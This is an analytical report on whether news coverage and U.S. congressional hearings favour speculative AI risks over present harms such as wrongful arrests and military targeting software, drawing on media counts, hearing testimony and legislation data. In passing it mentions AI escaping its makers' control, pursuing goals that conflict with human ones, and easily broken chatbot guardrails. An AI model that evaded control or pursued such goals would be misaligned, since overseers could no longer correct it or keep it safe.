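# Public attention to hypothetical future AI risks and to AI already in use, including in war

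## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) covers both present harms and future dangers. Present harms are damage that systems in use have already done, as when police arrest the wrong person after a faulty face match, or an army strikes the wrong building after software marked it as a target. In the future, more capable systems might take over most jobs, escape their makers' control or, at the extreme, pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2023, some researchers have complained that news coverage and legislative hearings dwell on the future dangers and neglect deployed systems, those already in use. Some of these critics count military AI among the neglected subjects.

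### How the dispute became prominent

Researchers who study bias and surveillance had been at odds for years with researchers who fear a loss of control over AI, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024). An open letter brought the dispute to a wide public. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, and dated 22 March 2023, called on all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The letter was less one-sided than its critics suggested. It first asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away jobs, and then whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us. Its proposed remedies included watermarks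 for synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes. It did not mention weapons or war.

The first objections came from people whose work the letter cited. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, supported the letter's call for watermarks but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the sensible parts. They wanted the agenda to include worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said more bluntly that ignoring active harms is a privilege that some people do not have.

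Many signatories were not thinking of extinction. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 early signatories, got 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and they signed mainly to make developers, regulators and the public pay attention. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but the findings are a reason not to assume that people who signed gave future risks priority over present ones.

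On 30 May 2023, the signatories of a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, and Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported more than 350 signatories that day, all of them researchers, executives or other professionals. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also contained a sentence, which few people remember, on the need to address the damage that AI already does. In the preamble, which DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the center also complained about attention, saying that people who worry about the most severe risks find it difficult to voice them. So in the spring of 2023 both sides believed that the public was overlooking their subject.

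Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, answered that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The existing harms they listed include wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They accused corporate laboratories of producing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" and urged policymakers to rely on research into actual harms instead. An editorial in the journal Nature had made a similar appeal in June. Bender has continued to make the argument, most recently about media stories of AI ending humanity (Tech Policy Lab, *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality*, 2026).

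Neither the list in Scientific American nor the one by Gebru and colleagues includes a military system. The best-known versions of the complaint concern civilian technology, so anyone who extends it to war needs separate evidence.

### Description, cause and effect

The complaint combines a description, a cause and an effect, which critics usually state together. Any one of them can be false even if the other two are true.

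The descriptive claim is that hypothetical future risks get more attention than deployed systems. Counting can settle this for a given set of texts and period. The claim doesn't imply that anyone is at fault, since a newspaper could have good reasons to run three stories on superintelligence for every story on faulty face recognition.

The causal claim is that journalists and legislators produce the imbalance through identifiable choices about whom to call as an expert or witness and which events to treat as news. Critics often look for an earlier cause in the AI industry. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in the magazine Undark in 2023 that companies find it cheaper to talk about a far-off threat than to repair the damage their products do now. He also argued that "doomsaying is great marketing", since a technology able to end the world must be powerful,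 though he thought most signatories of the extinction statement were sincere. His argument identifies a motive for companies but does not yet show that this motive influenced any editor or committee chair. More ordinary explanations also have to be ruled out. For instance, armies keep their software secret, and reporters will have trouble writing about systems they cannot see.

The effect claim, usually called the distraction hypothesis, is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and funding follows whatever society treats as a priority. If preventing extinction becomes a global priority, they reason, less of each is left for privacy, biased decisions, the effect of AI on workers and the military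 misuse of AI.

The last step is the weak one. Even if attention is finite, people might take the time they give to extinction from biased software, or from tax reform or football. Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue superintelligence could at least draw policymakers towards AI safety. In that case total attention to AI would grow, and present harms might even get more of it. Bristow and colleagues list how far resources are zero-sum among the two sides' real disagreements. Experiments can also address this question, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have run some. Counting stories cannot answer it, because testing the words "as a result" requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

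### Whose attention, and how to measure it

Communication researchers call the set of issues that get attention at a given time an agenda, and they distinguish three kinds. The media agenda consists of the issues in the news, which researchers measure by counting stories, sometimes weighted by length or prominence. The public agenda consists of the issues that people consider important, which researchers measure with surveys. The policy agenda consists of the issues that lawmakers and governments take up, which researchers measure by counting hearings, bills and laws. Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues come to be seen as important and others are left out.

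*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, a 1972 study by McCombs and Shaw, is the classic attempt to compare two of these agendas. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, which two or three things the government should concentrate on. Over nearly the same weeks, they collected political news and comment from the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political information. They sorted this material into 15 categories and separated major items, such as television stories of at least 45 seconds, from minor ones. The emphasis on issues in the major items correlated with the voters' emphasis at 0.967, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

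McCombs and Shaw said that this did not prove agenda-setting. Voters and editors may both have been following the candidates, and a large event such as a war can make an issue more prominent on every agenda at once. Later evidence is somewhat stronger. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate on AI, cites research by Shehata and Strömbäck in which issues with more coverage in traditional news media tended to become more important to the public over time. It also cites scholars who doubt that traditional media still have much of this power.

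*Datasets*, from the political scientists of the Comparative Agendas Project, covers about 103,000 congressional hearings since 1946 and 22,000 public laws since 1948. It also includes a sample of the New York Times Index and answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. The project sorts all of these records by the same topics, so a researcher can follow a subject across news coverage, polls and Congress. But the hearing data end in 2021 and the newspaper sample in 2016, before the dispute began, so testing the complaint requires new counts.

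Counts also miss framing, which means presenting an issue so that one aspect stands out. If two newspapers each run ten stories on military AI, one treating it as a race with China and the other as a danger to civilians, a count will show no difference between them.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is military software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions for people to approve. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats the two as separate concerns in its *Frequently asked questions*.

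Suppose a drone films a water truck and the software misidentifies it as a rocket launcher. In a decision-support system, that label appears on an officer's screen with a recommendation to strike, and harm follows only if a person acts on it. The officer may look at the film again, notice the hose and reject the recommendation. If the same software is in an autonomous weapon that someone launched an hour ago to search the area for rocket launchers, the weapon matches the truck to its target profile and attacks.

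Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe the risk from autonomous weapons as direct and the risk from decision support as indirect. They warn that this distinction is not always clear. An officer with many recommendations and little time may start approving whatever the software proposes, while the operator of an autonomous weapon may be watching it closely, ready to override it. They also point out that autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, whereas decision-support software can be used much earlier, when staff draw up lists of targets. Counts of news stories about AI may therefore miss some of its use in war, because a pilot may drop an ordinary bomb on a house that software picked out days before, and the report of the strike may not mention AI.

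Stewart and Hinds (2023), in *Algorithms of war*, observed that autonomous weapons tended to dominate discussions of military AI and that decision support got less attention. Two years later, Blanchard and Bruun judged that the policy debate still focused mostly on autonomous weapons, although reports from Gaza and Ukraine had raised interest in decision support. Both observations are experts' impressions rather than counts. If they are right, a researcher could find a lot of discussion of "military AI" but very little about the software that proposes targets.

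It is tempting to file autonomous weapons under the future and so to fit this imbalance into the general complaint. That would be a mistake. According to ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. Whether a system is in use and whether it is military are separate questions, and they give four combinations:

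| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| **In use** | Face recognition that leads to wrongful arrests | Software that proposes targets; autonomous weapons against radars and warships |
| **Hypothetical** | Automation of nearly all jobs | AI with authority over a nuclear strike |

Hanna and Bender compare the upper left cell with the lower row. The military version of the complaint is about the upper right cell. Reporters might neglect that cell in favour of superintelligence, which is the complaint, but they might equally neglect it in favour of other present harms, such as deepfakes and biased hiring software. A study that sorts stories only into "present" and "future" could find present harms well covered and miss the absence of stories about AI in war.

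People do not fit neatly into these categories either. In November 2026, United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes critics including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

### What a fair test needs

A test has to begin with a defined body of texts, with named outlets or committees, fixed dates and a stated rule for what counts as a text about AI. Other people can't check a sample that consists of one person's memory of a month of alarming headlines. The choice of texts can determine the result. In the Chapel Hill study, the correlation between voters' concerns and major news items was 0.96 for the New York Times and 0.30 for Time magazine.

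The categories must include military use, and a text must be able to belong to more than one. Existing records are poorly suited to this. The *Congressional Hearings Data Codebook* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2023) gives each hearing exactly one topic code, so a hearing on targeting software might be coded as defence or technology, but not both. Defence is also among the topics with the highest share of hearings that Congress did not originally publish. Most of these hearings are decades old, and in the House many concern matters like land transfers and military personnel, but committees still withhold some hearings, partly for national security reasons. A low count of public hearings on military AI is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than a low count on housing. The label "hypothetical" also needs a date, because a system that was speculative when a reporter wrote about it may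 be in service two years later.

The hardest requirement is a standard for how much attention would be proportionate. Suppose a careful count finds that 30 in 100 stories cover future risks and 20 cover present harms. To call that imbalance neglect, one has to say what the numbers should have been, and possible standards lead to different numbers. If attention should match the number of people already hurt, future risks deserve none. Under a standard of probability multiplied by severity, a small chance of extinction could outweigh everything else, though Richards and colleagues liken this kind of calculation to Pascal's wager and reject it. There is no particular argument for an equal split. Critics who write that the public gives "too much" attention to future AI are relying on a standard, usually without stating it.

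## What counts of news stories show

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the largest recent count, covers English-language news from 27 countries. Of the articles that reported any negative impact of AI, about 7% reported an existential risk, and half reported what the paper calls societal risks, such as lost jobs, fraud and manipulated elections. This lends little support to the idea that news coverage dwells on extinction. However, the percentages depend on a long series of filters and on labels assigned by a language model.

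### From 1.2 million links to 16,312 articles

The researchers searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 41 terms, including "artificial intelligence", "ChatGPT", "facial recognition", "predictive policing" and "autonomous weapon". They got 1,218,058 links to articles from January 2022 to October 2024. To exclude corporate and technical blogs, they kept only sites on a published list of national news outlets, which left 235,636 links. They then dropped outlets that had no left-to-right rating from the website Media Bias/Fact Check or that it classes as satire or conspiracy sites, which left 163,314. Because of paywalls and dead links, they could download only 42,853 of these articles, 43% of them from the United States.

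GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then checked whether each article described at least one impact of an AI system, good or bad, and flagged 32,439 articles. It summarized each negative impact in those articles in one sentence, which produced 47,731 sentences from 16,312 articles.

Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these sentences by hand. They began with a list of AI risks that other scholars had drawn from government and company policies. That list had no category for extinction, so they added one, which they defined as the extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilisation because of AI. They also added 15 other categories. GPT-4o then gave each of the 47,731 sentences a single label. The researchers merged the labels into 12 broad categories and reported results for the six in which the model had identified at least 70% of the relevant sentences in the hand-sorted sample.

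| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs and the economy, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, crime) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, loss of creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (hate speech, sexual images, violence) | 8.29% |
| Existential | 7.24% |
| Environmental | 1.86% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an article can report several kinds of risk. An article with one line about extinction near the end therefore counts as much as one entirely about extinction.

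Right-leaning outlets reported existential risks in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of any region, at 9.0%. In every region, existential risks were reported far less often than societal or legal risks.

### How far to trust the labels

Precision is the share of the items a classifier put in a category that belong there. Recall is the share of the items belonging in the category that the classifier found. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. A macro F1 score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

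GPT-4o had a weak macro F1 score of 0.60, and its label matched the human one for 64% of the sentences. Allaham and colleagues reviewed the mismatches and judged many of the model's labels defensible. They counted 155 of the 1,060 sentences, about 15%, as plainly mislabeled.

The model's performance varied widely around this average. It did worst on the 97 sentences that the researchers judged to describe no harm, recognising only about five of them. It must have labelled nearly all the others as some kind of risk, so the study probably overstates how much harm the articles reported. The model did much better on existential risk, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.95.

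Those two numbers allow a rough correction. The hand-sorted sample contained 38 sentences about existential risk. GPT-4o found 36 of them and wrongly added about 12 others, so it counted about 48 instead of 38. In the full set, it labeled 1,647 sentences as existential risk, or 3.5% of all negative impacts. If it made mistakes at the same rate there, the true number is closer to 1,300, or 2.7%. This correction is shaky because it rests on only 38 sentences.

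The prompt that the researchers printed also mistakenly defines "existential threats" as inequalities in access to AI, in nearly the same words as the entry for ethical issues just before it. Presumably somebody pasted the wrong definition. The model seems to have relied on the category's name, since it could hardly have agreed with the humans so often if it had followed the definition.

### Seven per cent of what?

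The 7.24% figure is a share of the 16,312 articles that reported a negative impact, which comes to about 1,181 articles. Those articles make up 3.6% of the 32,439 that described any impact, good or bad, and 2.8% of the 42,853 that the researchers collected.

For someone reading AI news at random, 2.8% is the best estimate of how often they will come across a mention of existential risk. The 7.24% figure measures how often journalists choose existential risk when they are already writing about danger. Comparing this study's 7.24% with another study's share of all AI articles would make existential risk look two or three times as prominent as it was.

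Ratios between categories don't depend on the choice of denominator. There were seven articles with a societal risk for every one with an existential risk. Critics claim that one kind of risk gets more attention than another, so a ratio is the natural way to test their claim.

But the seven-to-one ratio depends on how broad the categories are, and "societal" covers six kinds of risk, from unemployment to defamation. Discrimination, which is central to the critics' complaint, appeared in 13.0% of the articles and privacy in 13.6%, each a little under twice as often as existential risk. Environmental damage appeared only about a quarter as often as existential risk. These figures therefore support critics whose main concern is the electricity and water that data centres use, but not those concerned mainly with biased software.

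### Forecasts among the "present" harms

Allaham and colleagues conclude that news media appear more concerned with tangible present risks than with warnings about superintelligence. Their categories don't support that conclusion, because they are based on the subject of a harm and not on whether it has happened. The researchers asked GPT-4o for risks or harms that "have or may affect" people. An article reporting that a magazine replaced ten illustrators last month and an article predicting that AI will replace most illustrators by 2035 would both be classed under economic risks.

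This matters because economic risks were the largest single group, appearing in about 25% of the articles. Nobody knows how many of these were forecasts. If most were, hypothetical risks as a whole may have made up a large part of the coverage, even though their most extreme version was rare. The study is good evidence that extinction was a minor subject, but it provides little evidence on the wider claim that the media prefer hypothetical harms to actual ones.

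The same team's other 2025 study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), also has this problem, but in a different place. The team used almost the same procedure for the same months but limited it to the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They found 12,385 articles describing negative impacts and sorted the impacts into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The labels were far more reliable this time, with a macro F1 score of 0.90 on 300 hand-sorted impacts, probably in part because seven broad categories are easier to tell apart than thirty narrow ones.

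Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in about 36% of the articles, and malicious actors and misuse in about 33%. A domain called "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in about 19%, ranging from 14.4% in Australia to 21.4% in Israel. This domain includes AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones and AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm. It also includes systems whose decisions no one can explain and systems that perform unreliably, such as a driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian. Its share therefore doesn't measure how much of the coverage was about future AI.

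In the American articles, the researchers noticed that left-leaning outlets' coverage of "AI system safety" was about present shortcomings, such as ChatGPT's crude and easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. Two newspapers could therefore have the same score in this domain without covering any of the same subjects.

In the 27-country study, 6.7% of North American articles on negative impacts reported an existential risk. In the six-country study, 20.1% of American articles on negative impacts fell under system safety. The samples and definitions differ, so the figures can't be compared precisely, but they suggest that most system safety articles were about something other than existential risk.

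### Headlines in the spring of 2023, and later

The figures that best support the critics come from British headlines. For *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) read 671 headlines from January to May 2023 that contained a term such as "AI", "ChatGPT" or "Bard", the name of Google's chatbot at the time, and sorted them by theme. The largest theme, "impending danger", had 248 headlines (37%). That was more than three times the 77 (11%) under "negative capabilities", which Roe and Perkins describe as mistakes and failures that had already taken place. One of those 77 reported that a mayor was threatening to sue after ChatGPT claimed he had been jailed for bribery. Another 173 headlines explained the technology or announced a new product, and 89 described something useful it could do.

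This is compatible with the 7% figure partly because "impending danger" is much wider than extinction. It includes Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation", but also a Daily Mail headline about a quarter of jobs being at risk. Editors also write headlines to attract attention, and as Roe and Perkins point out, a headline can mislead readers about the article beneath it. An article may open with a warning but be mostly about copyright.

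The dates also matter, because the five months of collection included the pause letter and ended on the day of the extinction statement. The number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. An average over the 34 months of the 27-country study could easily hide a change like this.

The 11% figure for present harms may also be too low. The search terms favoured chatbots, and a report of a wrongful arrest with "facial recognition" in its headline would enter the sample only if the headline also mentioned AI. The definition of "negative capabilities" is also inconsistent, since the study's table describes the theme as unethical techniques that people could use to commit crimes, which is not the same as a failure that has already happened. The ratio of three to one is therefore imprecise, but many headlines would have to be misclassified to reverse it. For Britain in early 2023, the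 complaint that warnings crowded the headlines looks right.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Coverage rose tenfold after the launch, and journalists came to associate AI more closely with dangers and risks.

It doesn't seem to have lasted. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, an analysis of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classed 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative. Nearly two thirds were neutral both in tone and in whether they pointed to the present or the future, and the strongly slanted ones leaned towards opportunity. Two of the five main themes were stocks and market forecasts. Positive headlines can be as speculative as negative ones, but the more obvious complaint about that year's coverage would be that business news had crowded out harms of every kind.

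*Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three prominent American dailies, offers more direct evidence. Their coverage was mostly cautious and emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. This is nearly the opposite of what the critics describe, though three elite newspapers are a narrow sample.

Larger recent counts exist, but they were often made for other purposes. CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for corporate clients, analyzed 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 major outlets. According to its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic had 4%, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had a third of the coverage of AI leaders. These figures don't show which risks the articles discussed.

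### The missing military category

None of these figures measures coverage of military AI. The two studies by Allaham and colleagues probably collected such stories but split them among several categories. Both lists of search terms contain "autonomous weapon" and "weapons system", and most articles about AI in war would turn up under "artificial intelligence" anyway.

An article about an army whose software marked the wrong house as a militant's home, and whose officer approved the strike within seconds, could fit three categories in the 27-country study. The first is "violence and extremism", which includes the use of AI in warfare and is part of content safety, together with hate speech and child abuse material. The second is "operational misuse", which includes unsafe autonomous operations in the military and bad legal and medical advice. This category doesn't appear in the results because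 the model labelled the broader group that contains it too unreliably. The third is the existential category, where the researchers put sentences about loss of control that ends in war or the use of nuclear weapons.

The six-country study has a subcategory for "weapon development or use", but it also covers cyberattacks and biological weapons. The researchers report results only for the broader domain, malicious actors and misuse, which also includes scams and propaganda. The imaginary article might not even fall in that domain, since an officer who trusts a bad recommendation is not a malicious actor in the usual sense. GPT-4o could just as well have classified it under over-reliance, which belongs to human-computer interaction, or lack of robustness, which belongs to system safety.

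Israel's army, for example, was fighting in Gaza during much of the period, and 35% of the Israeli articles with negative impacts fell under malicious actors and misuse. The published figures don't show whether those articles were mostly about targeting software or mostly about deepfakes and online fraud. The Israeli sample also has only 266 articles, 190 of them from the Jerusalem Post.

The hand-sorted sample from the 27-country study gives a loose upper limit on the share of sentences about war. Of its 1,060 sentences, 12 concerned violence and extremism and 57 concerned operational misuse. If all of these were about war, they would make up 6.5% of the sample, plus any sentences about war that the researchers put in other categories. The real share must be a good deal lower, since both categories include much that is unrelated to the military.

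### Counting killer robots

An older study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), did give weapons their own category. The study, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. The study used word searches to detect four ways of framing it. Competition, such as an arms race or a battle for talent, appeared in 1,702 articles, a "world without work" in 688, an "economic gold rush" in 670 and "killer robots" in 480.

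The killer robots frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, when it was almost as common as the competition frame. That was a busy year for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks to ban such weapons. By 2020 the frame was the rarest of the four, with 96 articles, or 0.2%. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that early concerns about military AI may have become less prominent, at least for now.

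The killer-robot category is a poor measure of how much the press covered military AI in use, so this count doesn't prove that the press neglected the subject. The researchers define the frame as a description of a future in which weapons choose and attack targets without human supervision, which leaves out most of what armies were already doing with AI. Their search terms included "threat to humanity" and "existential risk" as well as "autonomous weapons" and "laws of war". An article about superintelligence that never mentioned a weapon could therefore count as a killer-robot story, while a report on analysts who used AI to sort drone footage would count only if it contained one of the phrases. The category includes some coverage of existential risk and misses much of the coverage of AI's present use in war, the two subjects that the critics' complaint contrasts.

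Killer robots' share of AI coverage fell mostly because other AI coverage grew sharply. The 96 articles about them in 2020 were well above the period's yearly average of 53. Someone who cares about the absolute number of stories, perhaps because a campaign needs a minimum of publicity to survive, would see the same data as fairly good news.

The killer-robot frame's share of AI coverage also depends on which sources are counted. Three services that distribute press releases, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied about 43% of the AI articles but only 36 of the 480 killer-robot ones. Without them, the frame's share over the nine years rises from 0.4% to about 0.6%. In the New York Times it was the most common of the four frames, with 121 articles, or around 3% of the paper's AI coverage, which is perhaps eight times the overall share. The database did not include the Wall Street Journal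 or the Washington Post.

The word searches also missed a lot. The researchers read 250 articles in which the search had found no frame, and six of them (2.4%) did contain one. At that rate, the search would have missed about 2,900 of roughly 122,000 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found, though the researchers treat the result as reassuring. The true number of articles with one of these frames might be close to double the published number, and there is no way to tell how many of the missing ones were about weapons.

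Newer counts that mention war are rare. *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars* (2026) covers 308 articles from 19 newspapers in 19 countries, with the war between Russia and Ukraine as its case, but it examines faked video and audio, not software that helps decide whom to bomb. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) does treat military use separately. It draws on 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026, and military use is one of a few "hot topics" that the company chose for a closer look, along with the backlash against AI among young people and the influence of chief executives. That a firm with corporate clients chose military AI suggests the subject had become hard to miss by 2026, but this is much weaker evidence than a share of coverage over several years would be.

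### Prominence and reach

All of these studies count each article, headline or extracted sentence as one unit, regardless of where it ran or how many people saw it. McCombs and Shaw were more careful in 1968, separating major news items from minor ones. In the six-country study, a Forbes article that a few hundred people open counts as much as a story at the top of the New York Times's front page, and Forbes is the largest American source, with 836 articles to the Times's 366.

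Counting readers instead of articles can reverse a result. Suppose that in one month a country's press publishes nine articles on biased hiring software, each with 5,000 readers, and one front-page story on extinction with 500,000 readers. Articles on the present harm outnumber those on extinction nine to one, but the extinction story has about eleven times as many readers, 500,000 to 45,000. People who complain about a month of alarming headlines may therefore be accurately recalling what was most widely read, even if a researcher's equally accurate count of articles seems to contradict them.

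Paywalls may also skew the counts. Allaham and colleagues warn that their six-country sample consists mainly of free news, and in the 27-country study they could not retrieve about three quarters of the articles on their final list. If subscription newspapers cover AI differently, and if legislators and other editors take their cues from them, the counts miss the coverage that most influences the policy agenda. The direction of any resulting bias is hard to guess.

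Counts also give more weight to stories that are easy to repeat. A famous executive's remark about the end of humanity can appear on forty sites by evening and may count as forty articles, while a year-long investigation of a welfare algorithm may appear only once. In such cases, counts overstate attention to future risks relative to present ones if attention is measured by reporting effort, but not necessarily if it is measured by what the public saw.

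Some of the alarm also appears in articles on other subjects. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three newspapers studied compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. If an article on biased hiring software opens with such a comparison, a classifier will count it as a story about discrimination, even though readers may mainly remember the comparison.

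## What the record of hearings and laws shows

Most of the AI provisions the United States Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025 were in annual defence acts, so military AI was plainly on the policy agenda. But most of those provisions promote the technology or order studies of it. Pentagon leaders testified before their oversight committees in the spring of 2026, a few weeks after AI software had helped American forces strike thousands of targets in Iran. Very few committee members asked what harm such software might do.

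### Six Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Three dealt with regulation in general, and the others with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all 15 hours of testimony.

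Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony, most about three lines long, into themes. Leach was looking for ideas about AI that witnesses and senators shared. Unlike the content analyses of news coverage, the study reports no frequencies, so it can show that an idea came up and how speakers used it, but not that it came up more often than another.

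Leach found three recurring ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and America has to lead.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but conceded that current systems could not. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out Altman's caveat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the cash value of AI with general human abilities at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the American stock market.

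Some speakers suggested that AI development was inevitable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Speakers also discussed national leadership in AI. Dally wanted to protect the American lead, and Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party.

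Leach argues that the promise of huge benefits made any harm seem acceptable, and so drew attention away from present harms such as automated scams and the pollution that AI causes. This differs from the complaint that Gebru, Bender and others made in 2023, because in Leach's account the speculation that displaced present harms was mostly about cures and prosperity. Fears about the future also came up. Altman worried that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Leach objects that neither then considered slowing development or limiting the companies' power.

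However, Leach did not set out to compare hopes with fears and did not count either. Of the 15 main quotations that Leach assigns to a numbered hearing, 14 are from the three general hearings on regulation, one is from the hearing on election deepfakes, and none is from the hearings on journalism and insiders. The examples therefore include almost nothing from the sessions most likely to have dealt with specific harms or with warnings from former employees.

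Leach also believes senators took these ideas from industry. The order of events supports this for cancer and climate change, which Altman mentioned before Blumenthal did. It doesn't support this for the genie or China. Booker mentioned the genie and Coons raised China at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies elsewhere, or senators and companies may just have shared a way of talking about technology.

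### Who testified

Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. The text gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place, and in another says that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen. The appendix lists 21 names:

| Leach's label | Witnesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | 38% |
| Technology industry and research | 3 | 14% |
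| Formerly technology industry | 2 | 10% |
| No listed tie to the technology industry | 8 | 38% |

Current industry figures were a minority, though adding the mixed group brings them to 11 of 21. "Overwhelmingly" is too strong either way. The last row covers four academics, three media executives and the official who runs New Hampshire's elections.

The labels also do not reliably show what people believe. The mixed group includes Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised the pause letter for ignoring active harms, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed it. Three of the eight pure industry witnesses ran young companies and testified about election deepfakes, which are a present harm. No witness came from the armed forces, which is unsurprising because other committees oversee them.

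Leach is openly critical of AI. The paper opens with Bender's view that "AI" is a marketing term, describes language models as machines that copy and do not learn, and concludes that the technology will never live up to its promises. These views don't invalidate the quotations, which anyone can check against the transcripts, but they affect what Leach counts as hype. A reader who expects AI to speed up medical research would probably read Altman's remark about cancer as a cautious forecast, especially since he said current systems could not do it.

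Other evidence suggests that hearings became more specific during 2023. Chamber of Progress' *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023) summarises a study of 28 AI hearings that year, in which the group used an AI model to identify topics. According to Ruth Whittaker, who wrote the study, lawmakers began the year by playing deepfake audio clips and discussing a new federal agency, and ended it by examining specific harms and remedies, one sector at a time. Republicans were far more likely to bring up China and competitiveness, and Democrats to bring up discrimination, misinformation and labour.

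Chamber of Progress is a coalition of technology companies, and many such companies wanted the change it reports. At the first Senate hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery had asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses instead of rules for the technology itself. Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no vote on its positions, which is some reassurance, but it still had an interest in describing the sectoral approach as a sign that Congress had learned something. Moving from a general regulator to sector rules is also not quite the same as moving from future dangers to present ones. Lawmakers were already addressing a present harm at the start of the year, when they played deepfake audio clips.

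### What Congress enacted

The best count of AI legislation comes from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies run by the Emerging Technology Observatory, part of the same Georgetown centre that counted killer-robot stories. The observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most are single sections of much longer laws, so the 147 documents come from about two dozen laws, though the observatory sometimes calls them 147 laws. Of the documents, 111, or 76%, come from National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that authorise military spending and set defence policy. Five of these acts became law during the period. The other 36 documents come from 19 miscellaneous laws.

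The most common area of application was "military and public safety", a category that includes weapons and intelligence but also disaster response. The pattern continued with the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI Governance Tracker Roundup 4* lists 37 AI-related sections in the act.

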